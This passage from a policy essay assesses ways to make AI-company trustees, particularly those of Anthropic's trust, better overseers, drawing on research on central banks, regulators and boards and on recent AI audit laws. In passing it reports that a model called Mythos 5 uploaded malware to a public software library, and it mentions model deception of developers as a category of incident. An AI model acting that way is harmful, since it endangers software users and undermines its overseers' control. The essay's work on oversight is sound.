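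To weigh the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the topics one member raised predicted what others talked about later. By this measure, newcomers became more influential after 1993, including with Greenspan, so better preparation apparently added more information than was lost to conformity. The measure does not show whether the newcomers were right, and Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

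The evidence for each effect has a weakness. When the researchers reran the comparison with a false date, October 1990, they found almost no significant effects, as they had hoped. But newcomers' extra use of numbers was about as large at the false date as at the real one. The researchers attributed this to noise because the result was not statistically significant, but it makes the use of numbers weaker evidence of preparation. The drop in dissenting language was no longer significant when the program sorted the text into 70 topics instead of 40. However, Meade and Stasavage (2008) had already found, by a different method, that members disagreed with the chairman less often after 1993, which makes the conformity more believable.

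Hansen and colleagues recommend publishing the parts of a meeting that members prepare and keeping the open debate private. The Bank of England does roughly this. Its rate-setting committee debates freely on the first day and reads prepared statements on the second, and the bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. Each trustee could likewise sign a short written reason for every director they choose and for any objection they raise when the company notifies them of a risky step. Ben Bernanke, one of Anthropic's trustees, chaired the American rate-setting committee, which publishes its transcripts after five years, so he would be familiar with the idea.

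Publishing trustees' signed reasons only after five or eight years would protect company secrets but weaken the incentive, because most trustees would have left by then and some would have retired. Publication also achieves little if trustees make the real decision privately beforehand. The Federal Reserve's committee follows, as far as its closed meetings allow, a federal law that stops official bodies from doing this, but five trustees can settle a matter by telephone before they meet. In Levit and Malenko's model, publicity also strengthens the wish to please whoever offers the next post. If that is an AI developer, signed reasons would show its managers which trustees had been easy to work with.

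### Limits on the next job

Requiring trustees to wait before working for the company would address this problem. Governments call the wait a cooling-off period. Under a one-year rule, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar could not have moved from Anthropic's trust to an executive post at the company in the same month.

US federal employees who earn more than a set threshold ($172,400 in 2021) may not contact their former agency on anyone else's behalf for a year after they leave. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, examined the employment records of 22 million federal employees and found unusually many salaries just below the threshold at 33 agencies. At those agencies, 49 per cent of regulators were apparently willing to give up about $6,400 in salary to avoid the restriction, so they must value the job options it would limit.

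The best test of whether such rules change how officials work comes from the SEC, whose staff were exempt until 2013. SEC salaries clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. SEC lawyers above the threshold, who now had fewer outside options, then brought more enforcement actions. This suggests that the prospect of private jobs had made them lenient.

Other evidence is less favourable to these rules. Law and Long (2012), in *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?*, studied American states that restricted which jobs public officials, including the commissioners who set electricity prices, could take after leaving office. The laws held down industrial prices for only three or four years and had no effect on the prices households and shops paid. Commissioners in those states served shorter terms, and fewer moved to private companies. Law and Long suspect the laws may also have discouraged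 ambitious people from serving.

Regulators may also change jobs for innocent reasons. According to PBS, a study by Seru and co-authors found that regulators left for banks when the economy was booming and bankers moved into regulation when it was not, which looks like ordinary supply and demand. *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports that a financial company's shares rose about 0.6 per cent when it announced hiring a former regulator, but investors may have valued the expertise as much as the connections.

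The length of the required wait before taking a new job matters more for trustees than for most officials, because the job can be so valuable. Suppose a trustee hopes for a job at the company worth $2 million a year for five years. If the company keeps the offer open, a one-year wait costs the trustee a fifth of the $10 million, which leaves most of the temptation. A three-year wait would cost three-fifths, and the company would be less likely to hold the job open that long.

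A long wait could harm recruitment, but Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that doubling the federal wait to two years would shrink the supply of government workers by only 0.13 per cent and reduce leniency by 0.5 per cent. Their estimates vary, though, as their 2023 draft implies that abolishing the restriction would increase leniency by 1.7 per cent, while a summary by Drexel University's LeBow business school puts the increase at almost 3 per cent. Trustees are also a special case, because an AI safety researcher who promises not to work for an AI developer may give up one of a handful of likely employers, while a former central banker gives up nothing.

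De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, argue for a conditional restriction on job moves, so that skilled officials don't necessarily lose good opportunities. A trust could allow an early move if someone independent of the company had reviewed and approved the trustee's record.

The rule would also need to cover more than salaried jobs, because people adjust their behavior to avoid a rule's restrictions. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street* found that staff in the US Congress kept their pay just below the level at which a 2007 law restricted their later lobbying. A trustee barred from employment could still accept consulting work. Donations raise the same problem, since some trustees run charities and Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their stock to charity. A large gift to a trustee's organization could influence that trustee as much as a job offer.

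### Who chooses trustees, and for how long

Anthropic's trustees need their colleagues' approval every year, which rewards being agreeable. A single long term with no renewal would remove that pressure. In China, independent directors who could not be reappointed dissented more often than those in their first term.

The evidence from the Federal Reserve is weaker. A full term for a governor is 14 years, though most governors join partway through one. Regional presidents serve five-year terms and depend on their own bank's directors for appointment. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects of publicity when they left out all the governors except Greenspan, and they suggest that presidents may care more about their careers because they answer to more people. Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, said that a young president with "a family to feed" tends to oppose the governors more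 moderately. But the presidents also worked far from Washington, so term length may not explain the difference.

A long single term also removes the threat of not being reappointed, so a lazy trustee would stay as long as a diligent one. If five trustees served five-year terms and one left each year, replacing a majority would take three years, while annual terms allow it within one year. The trust would therefore need a way to remove a trustee for neglect, and outsiders would have to be able to check the reasons so that colleagues could not use the process against a dissenter.

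Changing who chooses the trustees may matter more than changing how long they serve. Law and Long report a finding by Besley and Coate (2003) that electricity prices were lower in states where voters elected utility commissioners than in states where politicians appointed them, and their own analysis confirms it. The two groups of states may differ in other ways, and a low price is not always wise, but the result fits the idea that officials serve those who can replace them.

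Nobody can hold an election among all the people an AI disaster might harm. Outside bodies, such as a scientific academy or a group of universities, could instead nominate candidates for some seats. That would reduce the influence that the existing trustees, and the company they consult, have over who is chosen. An outside body has its own aims, though, and a government that appointed trustees might want the company to build military systems faster. The Ben & Jerry's dispute showed how far a board's priorities can shift when its members choose their successors, and outside nominators could shift them just as far in another direction.

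### Reports from auditors and evaluators

Trustees can hardly build a reputation for judging danger well if the company's managers decide what information they get. One remedy is to give trustees the right to see the findings of outside auditors, who check whether the company follows its procedures, and of embedded evaluators, who work inside the company and run their own tests on its models.

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Each company promised to control and monitor its models, to have an internal team check those controls, and to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess them. Each will also designate "an independent committee of the board" to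 receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will work out standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Anthropic already had a board committee for safety and risk, and the trust had chosen both its members. The promise about reports covers that committee, but not the trustees who elected its members.

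Illinois has gone further by requiring independent audits of AI developers, and is the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of the law applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

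The audits start in 2028. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these conditions:

- The developer must hire an outside auditor every year, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor's pay may not depend on the result.
- The auditor must see everything reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking.
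- The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the audit, and send the redacted report to the state.

The law does not require the developer to give the report to its board, and it never mentions trustees. It does require the developer to give employees who work on safety incidents a way to report dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Officers and directors accused in a report do not receive it.

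The auditor checks only compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks, and each developer writes its own framework, so a company with a lenient one could pass. The developer also picks the auditor and can replace a strict one the next year. Having the trust choose the auditor would remove this pressure on the auditor, and the law does not appear to prevent a company from agreeing to that.

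Illinois will also reveal little about near misses. An event generally counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or a catastrophic risk materializes. The exception is when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The malware that Anthropic's Mythos 5 uploaded to a public software library probably would not have counted. The state keeps individual incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymous totals, starting by 2029, which outsiders could not use to judge a particular company's trustees.

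The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The larger sum is about 0.002 per cent of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue, so stockholders and victims cannot use the law against a developer or its directors.

The accord and the Illinois audits are too new for anyone to measure their effect on a board. They probably help by making it impossible for trustees who have read a warning to claim ignorance later. Fear of blame would still seldom outweigh the certain downsides of stopping a project, so good information helps most when trustees already want to prevent harm.

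The same record could make trustees reluctant to receive detailed reports, because they may fear being sued for what the trust knew. Auditors may write blandly if they know their words could appear in court. Delivering the reports automatically would at least stop trustees from avoiding them by not asking for them.

### Pay held back

A trust could pay its trustees in cash, withhold part of their pay for several years, and cancel that part after a serious safety failure. The pay would not rise with the share price, so it would not give trustees a reason to favour profit. Exculpation and indemnification would not by themselves restore the cancelled pay.

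Deferred pay would be too small to matter much for a catastrophe. Suppose a trustee earns $100,000 a year, and the trust holds back half of each year's pay for ten years. After five years, $250,000 is at stake, so a 1 per cent chance of losing it is an expected loss of $2,500. In the earlier example, a selfish trustee would sacrifice at most $25,000 to stop the project. Deferred pay would raise that only to $27,500.

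Cancelling pay could do more to prevent near misses, which happen often enough to affect a trustee's income. At the near-miss rates assumed earlier, 60 per cent a year for a careless trustee and 30 for a careful one, a loss of $50,000 per incident would leave the careful trustee $15,000 a year better off on average. But a trustee who stood to lose $50,000 would also have a reason to agree that an incident was not serious, or to prefer that the company keep it quiet. Cancelling pay only when the company hides an incident or leaves a known fault unrepaired would avoid most of this problem. Someone other than the company's managers would have to decide when this had happened, because otherwise the managers could threaten the income of a trustee who challenged them.

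Direct evidence on held-back pay is lacking. The fines on Chinese directors suggest that modest losses can change behaviour, though dissent stayed rare afterwards. The long-term incentive pay that Archambeault and colleagues studied did not make restatements less likely, but it was stock-based and so rewarded a high share price. With held-back pay, trustees know in advance the most they can lose. Heavier personal liability sets no such limit, and it drove careful directors off Indian boards along with careless ones.

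### Ranking the proposals

The table ranks the proposals by how good the evidence is that they change behaviour, with the best-supported first.

| Proposal | Best evidence | Does it need a change of law? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish signed reasons | The Federal Reserve before and after 1993, with both good and bad effects | No |
| Limit later jobs with the company | SEC lawyers before and after the rule changed, with weak results from state laws | No, unless it is to bind every developer |
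| Longer single terms and outside nominators | Comparisons of Chinese directors and of US utility commissioners | No, unless a public body must make the appointments |
| Audit and evaluation reports to trustees | None yet on results | No, if the company agrees |
| Pay held back and cancelled after failures | Indirect, from fines on Chinese directors | No |

The first two are close. More data supports limits on later jobs, but the Federal Reserve's committee is more like a trust than a large agency is, because a few appointed experts there reach decisions together. Neither study involves a rare disaster.

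The fourth proposal is more urgent than its rank suggests, because the others depend on it. Signed reasons are of little use to outsiders if the trustees saw only what managers chose to show them, and nobody can fairly cancel a trustee's pay over a fault that no one reported.

Anthropic could make any of these changes through its trust agreement or its own contracts, and OpenAI could adopt similar rules for its foundation. But a company whose managers dislike close supervision has little reason to do so voluntarily. Illinois could address the information gap by amending its law to require that the full audit report go to the board and to any body that elects most of the directors.
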